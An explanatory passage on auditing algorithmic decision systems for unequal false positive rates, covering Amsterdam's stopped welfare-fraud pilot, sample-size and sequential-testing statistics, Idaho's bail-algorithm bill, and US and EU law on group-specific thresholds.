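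The correction almost closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the impossibility results, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

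### The pilot and why the city stopped it

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, told the journalists that the city could not say "definitely" that the model was not discriminating. He had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

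openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It describes the final evaluation as showing that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve, partly because the journalists' two articles differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, the city had nothing from the same period to compare the model with.

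The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The journalists could therefore be right that women fared worse in the pilot, and the city could be right that it couldn't tell whether this would continue. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as in the pilot, which De Koning's extra year might have provided.

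### How many people a test needs

Suppose the false positive rate is really 4% in group A and 6% in group B. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's "power"), using a test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the rates were equal. The number of innocent people needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 1,860. Smaller gaps require many more people, as do gaps of the same size between higher rates:

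| False positive rates | Innocent people needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,510 |

If B is a small minority, the auditor has to wait for enough of its members. When B makes up 10% of the innocent people, detecting a difference between false positive rates of 4% and 6% requires about 1,190 innocent people from B and 10,700 from A, more than three times the total needed for groups of equal size.

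The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which they are not if the same people appear repeatedly. The face-recognition test ran about 590 searches on pictures of Black women who were not in the database, but the pictures showed only 60 different women. The National Physical Laboratory's margin of error implies that the searches provided about as much information as 130 independent ones.

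An agency that investigates only the people it flags would also have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged people in each group to estimate how many of them are innocent.

Failing to find a difference does not show that the rates are equal. To show that the gap is within a tolerance, an agency has to rule out larger gaps, which takes a separate test with its own sample size. If both rates are 5% and the tolerance is two percentage points, the agency needs about 2,030 innocent people per group for an 80% chance of passing this test. A small sample makes the agency less likely to pass, even though it also makes a real gap less likely to show up as statistically significant.

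### Monitoring without false alarms

An auditor of a running system will usually check it more than once, and each check at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rates are equal and the auditor repeats the test at regular intervals on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

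Statisticians have developed tests that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% whenever the auditor looks and whenever they decide to stop. One of these works like a series of bets:

1. The auditor pairs each innocent person from A with an innocent person from B whom the system judged at about the same time, and ignores pairs in which it flagged both people or neither.
2. If the rates are equal, the flagged person in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either group, as in a coin toss.
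3. The auditor opens two imaginary accounts with £1 in each. The first bets a fifth of its balance on B every time, so it grows by 20% if the flagged person comes from B and shrinks by 20% otherwise. The second does the same for A.
4. If the two accounts together ever reach £40, which is 20 times the starting sum, the auditor concludes that the rates differ.

If the rates are equal, the bets are fair, so the average total stays at £2 whatever rule the auditor uses to stop. The total can therefore reach £40 at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average would be above £2. This is Ville's inequality.

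With rates of 4% for A and 6% for B, only about one pair in ten counts because exactly one person was flagged, and that person comes from B in about 61% of those pairs. The auditor needs roughly 2,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 1,860 for a single test at a fixed time. But a serious gap triggers the alarm much sooner, after about 290 pairs on average if B's rate is 12%.

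Pairing people who arrive together also prevents the problem in the earlier two-period example, where pooled rates differed only because the groups arrived at different times. If the system becomes stricter for everybody, both people in a pair face the same new rate, so the bets are still fair. However, this version tests for exact equality, and with enough data it will detect gaps too small to matter. An auditor who allows a tolerance also needs an estimate of the gap's size.

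### Idaho's proposal to require balanced errors

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned risk-scoring algorithms in bail decisions until tests showed them to be "free of bias". An algorithm would have had to predict successfully at the same rate for people inside and outside protected classes, and to have balanced error rates between them.

The bill did not define these rates, so a court would have had to choose how to read them. If predicting successfully means having equal precision, and balanced error means having equal false positive and false negative rates, the requirement would be almost impossible to meet where base rates differ. Chouldechova's equation shows that a useful tool could then comply only if it never flagged a harmless defendant. If both phrases refer to overall accuracy, a tool could comply and still have very unequal false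 positive rates, so the requirement would give harmless defendants little protection.

The Idaho Legislature removed the test, and its *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) instead requires the data and records behind each tool to be open to the public and lets defendants see how the tool calculated their scores. According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents in committee had asked whether strict rules on bias would hold back reforms that rely on such tools. Some advocates see the tools as a way to release people who are in jail only because they cannot afford bail. Greg Chaney, the bill's sponsor, said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, but he hoped openness would let outsiders expose any bias.

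Idaho's law on transparency in pre-trial risk assessments took effect on 1 July 2019 (EPIC, *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments*, 2019). The law could give outsiders the data to calculate false positive rates, but it does not require those rates to be equal.

### Whether separate thresholds are legal

American law mostly forbids setting a separate threshold for each group, which is usually the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from counting an applicant's race or sex against them. A court or police force that set thresholds by race would face strict scrutiny under the Constitution, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected. The Supreme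 Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard made that standard look even harder to meet.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if it applies the same rule to everyone and nobody intended to discriminate. The order does not make separate thresholds lawful, but it weakens the pressure on employers and lenders to look for gaps in error rates and reduce them by other means. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

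European Union law leaves slightly more room. Its directives prohibit treating people less favourably because of their race or ethnic origin in employment, social security and access to services, and similar rules cover sex. Both sets of rules allow "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. But in cases about the hiring and promotion of women, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected rules that give one group automatic priority and has required employers to consider each candidate individually. A fixed threshold for each ethnic group applies automatically, so it would probably fail that test.

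The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. That helps an agency measure its false positive rates, but it doesn't authorise the agency to decide cases by ethnicity.

The legally safest options apply the same rule to everyone at the moment of decision. The police could use a higher threshold for all searches, and an agency could collect better data on the group it predicts badly or choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. Amsterdam's method is harder to classify, because the city used nationality to weight its training records but not to score applicants. Courts have not settled how far an agency may use protected traits to train a model that then scores people without them.
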